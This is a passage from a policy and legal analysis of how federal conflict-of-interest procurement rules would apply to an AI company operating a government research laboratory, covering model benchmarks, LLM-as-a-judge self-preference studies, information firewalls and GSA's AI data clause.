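| Measures how well existing models perform, without proposing any requirements | Probably yes under these rules, though the tests raise questions of objectivity |

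The fourth task begins with job (a), training models for the government. The exception should cover the model that the laboratory trained for the government, but not a commercial chatbot that the vendor developed elsewhere. The vendor might argue for a broader reading, in which its years of developing frontier models mean it "participated in the development and design work" for any model an agency buys. That reading would leave almost nothing of the ban, since most manufacturers developed the products they sell. It also fits the examples poorly. The electronics company wrote specifications for equipment it had just developed, while the computer company wrote specifications for choosing among machines already on the market.

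An officer could write this distinction into the laboratory contract by listing the models that count as development work. For everything else, the contract would need a limitation on future contracting. The length of that limitation and its cost to the vendor depend on the wider conflict plan.

### Benchmarks and technical standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that testers use to compare models. Like a specification, it can be biased, even though every model is given the same tasks, because someone has to choose them. If the example vendor's model were unusually good with long documents, a benchmark full of long documents would favor it. The laboratory could also recommend a pass mark that falls between the vendor's score and its nearest rival's.

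Whether a benchmark leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement depends mostly on how an agency uses it. If the Treasury's work statement requires a score of 90 percent on a benchmark that the laboratory wrote, the benchmark is part of the requirement, much as the feasibility study was at Norfolk, and the vendor should not be allowed to bid unless an exception applies. Publishing the questions would not solve the problem, because the laboratory would still have decided what to test.

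A general benchmark is a harder case. Suppose the laboratory publishes one with no purchase in mind, and two years later the Treasury picks it from a dozen available tests. Arguing that nobody foresaw this would not help the vendor much, because GAO rejected the same argument in the Norfolk case. Two years looks like delay in the ordinary sense, but GAO read the whole phrase as being about subject matter. It also noted that the rule elsewhere covers work statements "growing out of" a contractor's services, which implies an even looser link in time. About fourteen months passed between the order for the Norfolk study and the request for proposals, and that gap did not decide the dispute.

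The vendor's better argument would be that the Treasury made its own choice. That argument failed at Norfolk because the study supplied so much of the work statement, but a benchmark that supplied one requirement out of fifty would be a much weaker basis for exclusion. GAO did not say how large a contribution justifies exclusion. Counting requirements would be a poor test, because a single requirement could still decide the competition if only one model met it.

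The Treasury might instead leave the benchmark out of its work statement and use it only to score the bids. Section 9.505-2, read literally, would not apply, because it mentions specifications and work statements but not evaluation criteria. An officer could still exclude the vendor, because conflicts under subpart 9.5 are not limited to the situations it lists. GAO treated this as a separate basis for the Navy's decision.

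The 2025 proposal, which is not yet in force, would close that gap. According to the Federal Register, a company would create biased ground rules if it "materially influenced" the requirement, the evaluation criteria or other procedures for choosing a winner. That wording fits benchmarks better than the present rule does, although people could dispute what counts as material.

Technical standards raise the same question on a larger scale. If the laboratory wrote a standard for protecting models against theft, and every agency then put it into its work statements, a literal reading of the rule could bar the vendor from selling models to any federal agency. A ban that broad would be hard to justify on the basis of one short security standard, and few AI companies would agree to run the laboratory on those terms.

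The government could avoid much of the problem by changing who drafts the standard. Several AI companies could work on it as industry representatives under official supervision, which would bring them within an existing exception. The vendor could send its own engineers, but the laboratory should then stay out of the drafting, because the vendor would otherwise be represented twice, once as a company and once as the government's adviser.

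For individual purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation already calls for agencies to prepare their own work statements in most cases. The laboratory could build a large collection of tests, and Treasury officials could decide which ones mattered and what score to require. The officials would need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the laboratory, and an agency with such people might not have needed much advice. The 2025 proposal also suggests seeking advice from more than one contractor, so the Treasury could ask a university or a rival company whether the collection left out anything important.

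## When the operator judges its own products (impaired objectivity)

Even if Treasury officials chose the tests and the passing scores themselves, the people running the tests and reporting the results at the example laboratory would work for a company that makes one of the models. The example vendor would face this conflict mainly in job (b), testing its own models and those of its rivals, but also whenever the laboratory chose whose models to buy.

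### The rule and the test that GAO applies

Under section 9.505-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency may not hire a contractor to evaluate offers if the contractor will evaluate its own offers or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". The section does not define these safeguards. It covers competitors' offers because a company can gain as much by underrating a rival's offer as by overrating its own. The example vendor therefore could not avoid the rule by leaving its own model out of a comparison.

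Read literally, the section covers little of job (b), because an offer is a bid. A laboratory that measures how well models find security flaws when no purchase is under way is not evaluating an offer. But the FAR's general definition of an organizational conflict of interest covers any contractor whose objectivity might be impaired, and GAO uses a broader test when it decides protests.

GAO's *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (2006) states that test most clearly. A contractor's objectivity may be impaired if the substance of its work could affect its other interests. In practice, GAO asks whether the work requires judgment and whether that judgment could help or hurt those interests.

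The Defense Information Systems Agency gave the manufacturer ITT an order worth more than $33 million for advice on managing the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that wireless equipment shares. ITT sold such equipment to the U.S. government, foreign governments and private customers, so the policies it recommended could affect sales of its own products and its competitors'. The contracting officer estimated that ITT would have a conflict only 7.3 percent of the time. GAO found almost no support for this estimate. The three-page supporting document consisted mostly of conclusions, and the agency had not seriously examined what ITT made or who its customers were. GAO upheld the protest against the order.

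Under this test, the amount of judgment matters as much as the money. If the example laboratory gave each model a thousand arithmetic questions and counted the correct answers, its staff would have few chances to favor anyone. But tests of frontier models usually require staff to decide how long a model may work on a task, which software tools it may use, and whether the model or the test caused a failure. Suppose the vendor's model fails because a tool crashed, and a tester lets it try again. If a rival's model fails in the same way and nobody investigates, the scores will differ even though no one has falsified anything, and the vendor's sales could benefit.

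The 2025 proposal has examples closer to the work of an AI laboratory. In one example in the Federal Register, a contractor working under an existing contract reviews its own products or services, or those of an affiliate or competitor, for government approval. The example laboratory would be in this position if the Treasury had bought the vendor's chatbot and asked the laboratory to confirm that the chatbot worked as promised. In another, a contractor helps an agency develop policies or regulatory procedures that may later govern the contractor or an affiliate. This would apply to the laboratory if it helped the Department of Commerce write rules on the tests a developer must pass before releasing a model, because the vendor would have to pass them too.

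Oddly, the proposal lists scoring bids and recommending goods that an affiliate might supply as examples of biased ground rules rather than impaired objectivity. In the 1995 health care case, however, GAO treated bid scoring as impaired objectivity. The label would matter because the proposal lets officers accept some of the risk from impaired objectivity but none from an unfair competitive advantage. The example vendor would therefore have a reason to describe its purchasing advice as mere testing.

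### Why a firewall usually fails

A firewall keeps information from passing between parts of a company. In the health care case, the affiliated companies kept Lewin-VHI's evaluators apart from the sister company and did not tie the evaluators' pay to the result. GAO accepted that these steps may have prevented leaks and pressure, but it called such a firewall "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity. Even without secret information, the evaluators could tell which bidder's success would benefit their corporate group.

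The details help explain GAO's skepticism. Lewin-VHI's staff left the first scoring of one especially subjective part of the mental health proposals to another consulting firm. They then attended the meetings about those scores, held in Lewin-VHI's offices, and challenged the other firm's reasoning as "devil's advocates". Some scores changed. When the agency combined cost and technical quality, the two leading bidders were less than 0.2 percent apart, so even a slight bias could have changed their order.

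GAO found this conflict impossible to mitigate because the subcontract was so large, Lewin-VHI had long played such an important part, and the evaluation was largely subjective. It did not hold that all such conflicts are impossible to mitigate, but the example laboratory would have much the same problems if it ranked models for a large federal purchase.

GAO's *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc.* (2008) applied the reasoning of *Aetna*, which involved two affiliated companies, to two teams within one company. Systems Research and Applications Corporation (SRA) already did engineering work on the Drug Enforcement Administration's main computer system. The agency then chose SRA to operate and maintain its computers, a job that included commenting on engineering designs, including some of SRA's own. The agency saw no conflict because SRA would not sell the equipment for those designs. But frequent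 criticism of the designs could hurt SRA's performance ratings and its chances of winning later contracts. Nortel, the losing bidder, suggested that SRA might "subconsciously pull its punches".

The agency had other defenses that an AI laboratory might also try. It said that officials made the final decisions and would vet SRA's advice, but it did not explain how. It also said that design meetings took only 2 percent of the contractor's time, but the chair of its own evaluation panel put reviews at 10 to 15 percent. GAO thought even a small amount of review could be important. SRA had offered to separate the two teams if necessary, but GAO found this would be of "little, if any, help" because both would still have an incentive to benefit SRA. GAO did not disqualify the company, but the agency had to study the conflict properly and reopen discussions with the bidders.

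More recent decisions take the same approach. In GAO's *A Square Group, LLC* (2024), a federal health agency wanted a contractor to check payment data from the government's health insurance exchange. A subcontractor of the winning bidder already helped run the exchange. According to Mondaq, the bidder promised to keep the subcontractor's staff from reviewing data their colleagues had generated. GAO upheld the protest because the agency had not reasonably considered this plan. In a protest by a company called Solutions71, which is closer to the example vendor's situation, GAO objected that the winner's corporate affiliate held another contract that required it to review the winner's work.

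An agency can also be too strict. In *AT&T Government Solutions, Inc.* (2008), the Navy had disqualified AT&T from a computer security contract because it expected that the company would evaluate its own products. AT&T protested that the Navy did not subscribe to those products and had ignored its mitigation plan, and GAO upheld the protest. In *Overlook Systems Technologies, Inc.* (2006), GAO let an accepted mitigation plan stand after the Air Force had reviewed the conflict a second time.

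The example vendor's interest can influence the people who write its test reports even if they own no shares in the company and never hear from its sales department. They can guess what results their employer would like, and few people enjoy telling their employer that its main product ranked third.

The 2025 proposal partly accepts this objection. It states that barriers may reduce the risk that an affiliate's interests will influence a contractor's judgment, for instance by keeping executives with a direct interest in the affiliate's performance out of the contract work. It also warns that a firewall meant to limit information sharing may not be enough. A plan for the example laboratory would therefore have to control who can hire, promote and instruct the testers, as well as who can open their files.

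### Giving the work to an independent firm

The alternative is to have a company without the conflict do the affected work. According to the Federal Register, this helps only if the conflicted company has no input into or influence over how the other company does the work. ITT proposed something similar, with subcontractors behind a firewall. GAO thought this unrealistic because ITT's tasks were so closely connected, and because ITT's staff would have to answer questions on the spot in meetings with industry, with no time to call in a subcontractor.

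Testing finished models is easier to separate than spectrum policy. An outside firm could test the example vendor's model and its rivals' and report the results. But if laboratory staff chose the tests beforehand, or summarized the report for the Treasury afterward, the vendor's judgment would again affect the evaluation. Separation would also prevent the firm from freely consulting the laboratory researchers doing job (a), who may know a great deal about how models fail.

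Who hires the firm also matters, because a subcontractor that depends on the vendor for its next job has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out outside reviews of their models. They have also sought significant control over what the reviewers may publish, citing trade secrets, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for such reviewers the month before.

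An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern and that have no other significant business with those companies. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's independence standard is too weak because it omits recent employment and pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using future access to its models as leverage. The government could reduce this pressure by hiring and paying the evaluator directly, or by sending the work to an independent testing laboratory.

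### Buying models from the parent company

The example laboratory would also be a customer. Its researchers would probably want a commercial model to help them write code, and the example vendor sells one. At a DOE laboratory, section 970.4402-3 of the DEAR, *Purchasing from contractor-affiliated sources*, lets an operator buy from an affiliate as it would from anyone else, on four conditions:

- the operator's purchasing function is independent of the affiliate that would make the sale;
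- the same terms would apply to a purchase from an outside company;
- the operator makes the award under procedures that permit effective competition and have the contracting officer's approval;
- the agreement is legally enforceable, if the two are separate corporations.

The first condition would be hard to meet if the laboratory were a division of the vendor, because its buyers and the vendor's salespeople would answer to the same executives. Even in a subsidiary, the buyers can run a fair competition on price, but researchers may in effect make the choice by telling them which model works best. The condition does not mention researchers, and if many of them had come from the vendor, they might prefer its model simply because they were used to it.

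The competition requirement has an exception for technical services in which the affiliate has special expertise, provided that the operator documents the reason. The example vendor has special expertise in its own model, but every seller has special expertise in its own product. A contracting officer should ask why no other company could do the job, and should decide in advance whether access to a model counts as a technical service.

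The terms are stricter when an affiliate does the operator's contract work than when it supplies goods and services to support that work. Suppose the laboratory wanted the vendor's commercial engineers to train a model that the government had hired the laboratory to train. DOE would have to authorize this. If the fee had been negotiated on the assumption that the laboratory would do the work, DOE would normally require the affiliate to forgo its profit or the operator to accept a lower fee. Otherwise, the vendor could collect one payment for managing the work and another for doing it.

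These conditions protect the government's money better than they protect its test results. The laboratory would find it awkward to advise the Treasury to buy a rival's model after choosing the vendor's for its own researchers.

### When a language model grades the answers

Reading thousands of long answers takes time, so testers often have a language model grade them, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. If the example laboratory used the vendor's model as the judge, a bias in the model could affect the scores without any employee intending it, and separating the staff would not prevent this.

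This bias is hard to measure because answers from a judge's own family (models from the same developer or line) may actually be better. *League of LLMs* (2025) found that OpenAI models gave answers from their own family an average score of 79.94 and other answers 70.94, but some of that gap could reflect differences in quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. They used four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model graded its own answers, only those of other models in its family and of models from other families.

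All four model families did better with their own judge than with the other three. The advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and was 6.7 overall. It remained when the researchers took account of blind human ratings, although the two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 items. Familiarity may explain part of the advantage, since text from a judge's own family is easier for it to predict. Adjusting for that reduced the measured effect by 61 percent. The judges also picked a different winner 55.4 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

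Some earlier findings of self-preference have not held up well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that cannot solve a problem may choose almost at random, and so will sometimes pick its own wrong answer. They therefore compared how often a judge voted for its own inferior answers with how often it voted for equally inferior answers from other models. When they repeated four earlier experiments this way, about half of the results lost statistical significance. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1 percent of the vote, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers from other models. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was still 22.9 points.

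Hiding the models' names is an obvious safeguard, but findings differ on how well it works. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges of sets of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. Those answers were ordinary prose, so the judges may have favored a familiar style even without names.

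*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that fixed scoring criteria do not fully solve the problem either. The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Newer models may be fairer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 showed no consistent preference for their own families. For the quality of written descriptions, the GPT judge gave its own family 0.48 and the Gemini family 0.60.

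None of these studies examined a government laboratory, and most of the models are old by late-2026 standards. The studies also provide no evidence on whether a company's employees are biased. Where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program runs correctly, the laboratory needs no judge. For open-ended answers, though, a few points could decide a ranking. The 6.7-point advantage reported by Awuni and colleagues was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used ranking.

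The contract for the example laboratory could forbid using the vendor's model as the only judge, require judges from several developers, and require people to check a sample of the grades. A judge that the laboratory had trained itself under job (a) might not be neutral, because the same company would have trained both it and the vendor's commercial models, perhaps with similar methods and data.

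### The case for letting vendors assess their own models

The example vendor's engineers would know how they trained its model, what it failed at before release and which weaknesses an outsider might miss. The Pentagon has accepted a version of this argument. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that required the companies to help forecast the risks of frontier AI models, including their own. The contracts, which reporters obtained for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), describe the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and their help as a way to avoid strategic surprise.

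Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies have so far based their forecasts on little evidence and tended to stress risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She would rely on independent assessment instead. The companies may know more than anyone else about their models, but the worry is that they also have the most reason to slant what they report.

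An agency can use a company's knowledge without asking the company to judge its own products. The example vendor could hand over its training records and a list of known failures for someone else to interpret. This only partly solves the problem, because the vendor would still choose which failures to list, and the government may have few people who can interpret them.

Expertise does not excuse the conflict, however. In the Nortel case, an agency official testified that it would be "negligent" not to get the operating contractor's view of the designs, and that the agency would ask for it even if the contractor had drawn them. GAO cited this testimony in rejecting the agency's claim that it had other sources of advice. If the example vendor's engineers were the only people who could test its model properly, the government would have just as much trouble finding someone to check their work.

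## What the operator learns inside the laboratory (unequal access to information)

Running the laboratory would also give the example vendor nonpublic information that its competitors lack, and some of it could help the vendor win contracts. Even if the laboratory's staff tested every model fairly, the vendor could still learn how its rivals built their models.

This could happen in all three of the laboratory's jobs. It would be hardest to control in job (a), training models for the government, because much of what people learn by training one frontier model is useful for training the next.

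### Other companies' secrets

Under section 9.505(b) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a bidder has an unfair advantage if it holds either of two kinds of information. The first is proprietary information, such as a rival's trade secrets, that the bidder obtained from a government official without proper authorization. The second is source selection information, the nonpublic material an agency prepares for judging bids, such as scoring plans and rankings. Source selection information counts if it is relevant to the contract, is unavailable to some competitors and would help the bidder win.

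The ban on unauthorized disclosures would rarely apply to the laboratory's ordinary work. If a rival sends the laboratory an unreleased model for testing, no official has leaked anything, and the laboratory is entitled to have the model. Section 9.505-4 covers this kind of authorized access, where a contractor needs other companies' secrets for government work and can use "the leverage of the contract" to get them. A rival would not normally explain its training methods to the example vendor, but it might have little choice if the Treasury would buy only models that the laboratory had examined.

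A contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while providing advisory and assistance services must sign an agreement with those companies to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary, and to use it only for the purpose for which the owner supplied it. The contracting officer must obtain copies of the agreements. The restrictions also help the government, because companies are more willing to share proprietary information if they expect it to be protected.

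In the regulation's example, an agency selects Company A to study the use of lasers in communications, and plans to ask firms doing research in the field to share proprietary information with Company A. The contract must require Company A to sign agreements with those firms, and must forbid it to use the information in supplying lasers to the government or for any purpose other than the intended one.

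Under the ban on other purposes, if a rival's model came with a description of its training, the vendor could not use that description to win a Treasury contract or to improve the chatbot it sells to banks.

However, the protection does not cover information that a company hands over voluntarily without restrictions, or information that is freely available elsewhere. A rival that sent the laboratory a technical report with no conditions attached could lose its protection. The agreements would also be hard to enforce. The rival would have to notice that the vendor's next model used its method, and then show that the vendor had not found the method independently, which would be difficult because companies working on the same problem quite often find the same answer.

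Section 9.505-4 requires these agreements only for advisory and assistance services. Testing models and advising buyers probably qualify, but training models for the government may not. The 2025 proposal would remove this doubt by requiring any contractor that gains access to another company's proprietary information through a government contract to sign a nondisclosure agreement with that company, according to the Federal Register. A contracting officer could put the same requirement into the laboratory contract now.

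### Natural and unfair advantages

An incumbent, the company that already holds a contract, nearly always knows more about the work than other bidders. The 2025 proposal would allow a natural advantage from "knowledge and expertise developed during contract performance", much as the current rules allow the advantage a developer has. The incumbent's advantage may be unfair if it has also had access to inside information.

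The Federal Register gives two examples of unfair access. In one, a contractor helping an agency close out completed contracts sees another contractor's proprietary information. In the other, a former official who saw proprietary or source selection information helps a bidder prepare its proposal. In both, the company gets better at its job and also gains specific nonpublic facts.

Suppose the laboratory's engineers spend three years running models on the Treasury's computers. The skill they gain is a natural advantage. If the Treasury also shows them a rival's confidential prices, that gives them an unfair advantage. The Treasury's log of every failure in those three years is a harder case. The engineers' skill at repairs is experience, but the log is a government record that any bidder would find useful. The Treasury could give the log to all bidders, as the Navy did with the feasibility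 study in the Norfolk case. The engineers would still know more than anyone else, and the rules would allow that.

The reasons for tolerating natural advantages are much the same as those for letting developers compete for production. But these advantages are easiest to distinguish from access to secrets when the secrets are in documents. An AI researcher's expertise may consist largely of knowing which methods work, and that may be what a competitor would most like to know.

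The proposal's requirement for hard facts would also keep officers from disqualifying a company over an advantage that is speculative or too remote from the purchase, or merely because the company could act in bad faith. This would protect honest incumbents from rumors. But it would also make a justified complaint hard to prove at the example laboratory, since a researcher who mentions a useful method over lunch leaves no record.

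### The three conditions in the 2025 proposal

The proposed definition of unequal access has three conditions:

- the government provided the company or its affiliate with access to the information;
- the information is not available to all potential bidders;
- access to it would help the company win the contract.

The second and third conditions would often be easy to meet in job (a). Rivals would not have the laboratory's training records, and those records would help a company bidding to build a similar model.

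The first condition is harder because the laboratory's own staff would produce most of the information. Suppose they discover that a model gets better at reading engineering drawings when it sees its training data in a certain order. The government paid for that discovery, but no official told the staff about it. The vendor would call it expertise developed during the contract, and therefore a natural advantage.

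An officer could reply that the government provided access by supplying the computers, the data and the contract itself. The proposed policy partly supports this, since it covers access gained "in connection with" another government contract. But if that were enough, almost everything an incumbent learned would be suspect, and the proposal is plainly not meant to reach that far. The officer's argument is stronger than the vendor's for data that an agency gave the vendor's staff, but probably weaker for methods the staff discovered themselves.

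Even when all three conditions are met, the proposal treats disqualification as a last resort. The officer could instead share the information with every potential bidder, early enough for them to use it. If the information belongs to another company, the officer must first get that company's permission.

Sharing works well for a maintenance log but badly for much of what an AI laboratory holds. No rival would agree to let the Treasury distribute its unreleased model, and the government could not post classified results online. A poorly designed remedy can also doom an award. Inside Government Contracts, a blog from the law firm Covington, included an example among its October 2026 protest decisions, involving an attempt to fix an accidental disclosure of proprietary information.

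### What could reach the parent company

Five kinds of information could pass from the laboratory to the rest of the example vendor. The table shows how the general conflict rules would probably apply if the vendor used each kind to win a federal contract or to improve its commercial products. It leaves out DOE's additional restraints.

| Information | Use in winning a federal contract | Use in commercial products |
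|---|---|---|
| Training methods developed at the laboratory | Probably allowed, as a natural advantage | Not covered |
| Results of failed experiments | Probably allowed, as a natural advantage | Not covered |
| Classified test results | Covered, if they would help the vendor and competitors lack them | Not covered, although secrecy laws restrict disclosure |
| Rivals' models submitted for testing | Covered by agreements with the rivals | Covered by the same agreements |
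| Agencies' buying plans | Covered, if nonpublic and useful in the competition | Not covered, but of little commercial value |

Knowing which experiments failed may be valuable to the vendor, because developers try many approaches before they settle on one, and each trial uses expensive computing time. If a tenth of the laboratory's $2 billion yearly budget went to approaches that did not work, a list of them could save the vendor up to $200 million a year in repeated work. It would also be almost impossible to catch anyone using the list, because avoiding a failed approach leaves no trace in the product, whereas copying a method leaves some.

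Classified test results raise a different problem. Suppose the tests show that the vendor's model is poor at finding faults in military radio software. A laboratory employee with a security clearance is not allowed to tell the vendor's product team about the result, but could still suggest, without giving a reason, that the next model needs more practice with radio software. A promise not to disclose the result would not clearly prevent this, so the contract should restrict use as well as disclosure.

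Such results do not clearly fall into either category in section 9.505(b) unless an agency uses them to judge bids. The rules can still apply to them, because GAO's category of unequal access covers nonpublic information more generally.

Buying plans are the most conventional item. In job (c), the Treasury might tell the laboratory that in two years it will want a model that runs entirely on Treasury computers. The example vendor could start building one immediately, while its rivals would have to wait for the public announcement. The Treasury could solve much of this problem by publishing the plan as soon as it tells the laboratory.

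### The gap for commercial products

The test in section 9.505(b) applies only to a contractor "competing for award of any Federal contract". That limit is sensible for a purchasing rule, but it excludes most of the example vendor's business. If laboratory methods increased the vendor's $49.6 billion in other sales by 1 percent, it would gain $496 million a year, more than all its federal sales.

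The usual remedies would not affect this gain. Even if the government barred the vendor from every later AI contract, the vendor could still use what it learned to sell models to banks and hospitals. A bid protest would not help a competitor, because GAO does not review which models banks and hospitals buy. If the vendor had misused a rival's own secrets, the rival could try to enforce its agreement, but the rival would have no such agreement covering methods that the laboratory had developed for the government.

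Section 970.0905 of the Department of Energy's acquisition rules comes closest to filling the gap. It requires restraints on technical transfer of information to the operator's parent, whether or not the parent is bidding for a federal contract. Those restraints could therefore stop the example vendor from using a laboratory training method in a commercial model. But a clause that mentioned only documents and data would not cover most of what a researcher remembers from the work.

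The FFRDC rules in section 35.017 offer less protection, because the duty not to compete with private companies falls on the laboratory rather than its parent. An agency could argue that a laboratory breaks the spirit of the rule when it passes information to a parent that sells the chatbot. The agency would have a stronger case if the contract said so explicitly.

DOE's standard technology transfer clause, DEAR 970.5227-3, requires the operator to give wide notice of laboratory technologies that are ready for transfer to industry. With some exceptions, the operator must also get the contracting officer's approval before it licenses or assigns intellectual property to its own corporate affiliates. If the example laboratory patented a new kind of computer chip, the vendor could not quietly arrange an exclusive license for itself.

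This would help much less with training methods. The clause deals with patents, copyrights and similar legal rights, and a list of failed experiments is unlikely to become any of these. The same is true of many small decisions about how to mix training data or when to stop a training run. The vendor could use such knowledge without asking for a license. To control it, an officer would have to extend the approval requirement to unpatented methods and research results.

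One could argue that the government should not try to close the gap completely. Laboratories are supposed to help industry, and taxpayers gain little if a useful method goes unused. If the example vendor uses the method to make better models, its customers benefit, including federal agencies. Strict limits might also drive away the companies best qualified to run the laboratory.

This is a good argument for spreading the method, but a weak one for giving it to one company first. The laboratory could publish its methods or license them to all American developers on equal terms. But the government may want to keep some frontier training methods secret, for fear that hostile states or criminals would use them. The vendor's rivals would then be unable to use those methods, while the vendor's employees continued to use them every day. This advantage might last longer for more dangerous methods.

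### Why the information is hard to contain

A researcher who leaves the laboratory for the vendor's commercial division can still remember what worked, even after returning every laptop and document. A nondisclosure agreement can forbid the researcher to describe a method, but it can hardly prevent a skeptical look when a new colleague proposes something that failed at the laboratory. The researcher may not even remember which ideas came from there.

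Researchers also leave for rival companies, so competitors would learn some of the same things, which reduces the vendor's advantage. But a rival must persuade someone to resign, whereas the vendor could repeatedly transfer employees internally and plan those transfers around the projects it most wanted to know about.

A model trained on laboratory data presents a similar problem. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, to make it better at predicting the data. Most of the data does not survive as readable text, but the model retains patterns from it and can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Inspecting the weights does not reliably show what the data contained. If the example vendor trained a commercial model on laboratory records, deleting those records afterward would not remove their effect on the model. The dependable remedy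 would be to retrain the model without them, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model.

The vendor could also benefit from the records without removing any original data from the laboratory. It could ask the laboratory's model many questions and train its commercial model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The commercial model could then acquire some of the abilities that the government had paid for. A restriction on the laboratory's data should therefore also cover its models' answers and anything trained on them.

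The same applies to rivals' models. A tester could save the models' answers during job (b), and the vendor could train its own models on them. If an agreement protected only a rival's weights and source code, the parties might dispute whether it also covered the answers, particularly if the rival later sold public access to the same model.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The government has begun to write contract terms for AI vendors that handle its data. On September 28, 2026, GSA, which runs purchasing programs for the whole government, announced the final text of a clause on protecting data in large language models. The clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own regulations and plans formal rulemaking later.

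The June 2026 draft prohibited vendors from using government data for model training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. Alston Privacy explained that the draft defined this data as everything the government submitted to the model and everything the model generated under the contract. Unlike section 9.505(b), such a ban applies even if the vendor never uses the data to compete for a federal contract.

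The final clause narrows the definition of outputs to exclude both technical information that the system generates and the vendor's background data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Background data includes intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the vendor developed independently of it. If the example vendor claimed a training method as background data, the government would have to work out when and where the vendor's engineers had developed it. That would be difficult if the same people had worked at both the vendor and the laboratory.

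The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records also count if they are revealing only when combined. Suppose the Treasury's requests to a chatbot about cryptocurrency tax triple within a month. No single request discloses a plan, but the vendor could guess from the increase what the Treasury would soon want to buy. The ordinary conflict rules could cover that guess if it helped the vendor win a contract, but the Treasury would find it easier to protect the records at the start than to prove later what the vendor had inferred.

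Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that it helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and undermining a product's performance. Vendors have legitimate reasons to look at usage records, such as finding out why a model is slow. The clause lets support, security and hosting companies see only the government data they need to perform the contract.

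Vendors must report material violations within 72 hours, and the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Subcontractors that handle government data also have obligations. Will reported that Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia, in comments on the June draft, had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The principle suits the example laboratory, where sensitive data could reach a commercial team that did not help build the government's model. But the 72-hour deadline would help more with a stolen file than with a method someone remembers, because the vendor may never know that the method has been used.

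The clause would not, by itself, protect the laboratory. It is a GSA contract clause, so it would cover the example vendor's chatbot sales through GSA but would not automatically be part of a DOE contract to run a laboratory. It also applies when the government buys a language model, but generally not when a contractor uses one internally. The laboratory's researchers would be the contractor's employees, so if they pasted unpublished results into the vendor's commercial model to get help with their code, the vendor could treat this as internal use, even though the results would be on its own servers.

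A contracting officer can bring internal tools under the clause by identifying them. The officer for the laboratory contract could likewise list the researchers' AI tools by name and forbid the vendor to keep or train on anything the researchers type into them.

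## How mitigation plans and firewalls work

The officer could put many restraints into the laboratory contract, such as a ban on keeping what researchers type into an AI tool. The FAR sets out how to choose among them, and the officer should do most of this before any company bids.

### From first suspicion to signed clause

Suppose DOE plans a competition to run the example laboratory, and its contracting officer expects the example vendor to bid. Under section 9.506 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an officer who needs information about likely bidders should look inside the government first, in contract files and among purchasing and audit staff. Outside sources such as trade journals and credit reports come next. The vendor's $400 million in yearly federal sales would turn up quickly. If the officer sees a significant potential conflict, the procedure continues as follows:

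1. The officer writes an analysis that recommends a way to deal with the conflict, and drafts a notice to bidders and, if necessary, a contract clause.
2. A more senior official, normally the chief of the contracting office, weighs the benefits and drawbacks for the government and the likely bidders, then approves, changes or rejects the recommendation in writing.
3. The officer puts the approved notice in the solicitation. It describes the conflict and the proposed restraint on the winner's later business, and may say whether the terms are negotiable.
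4. The officer considers what bidders say in response, negotiates the final wording with the winner where appropriate, and resolves the conflict before award.
5. The signed clause states what the restraint covers and when it ends, which must be a specific date or an identifiable event.

Before spending money on a bid, companies can see from the notice what they would have to give up if they won. The notice also limits what the officer can fairly concede later. If the officer announced a five-year ban on selling models to the Treasury and then cut it to one year for the example vendor, a rival that had not bid because of the ban would have good reason to object.

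A restraint can last for the life of a system that the contractor guided. If another office takes over the purchase during that time, the first office must tell it about the restraint and send it a copy of the contract. An operator may run a laboratory for decades, so the officer who signs the example laboratory's contract could well retire before it ends.

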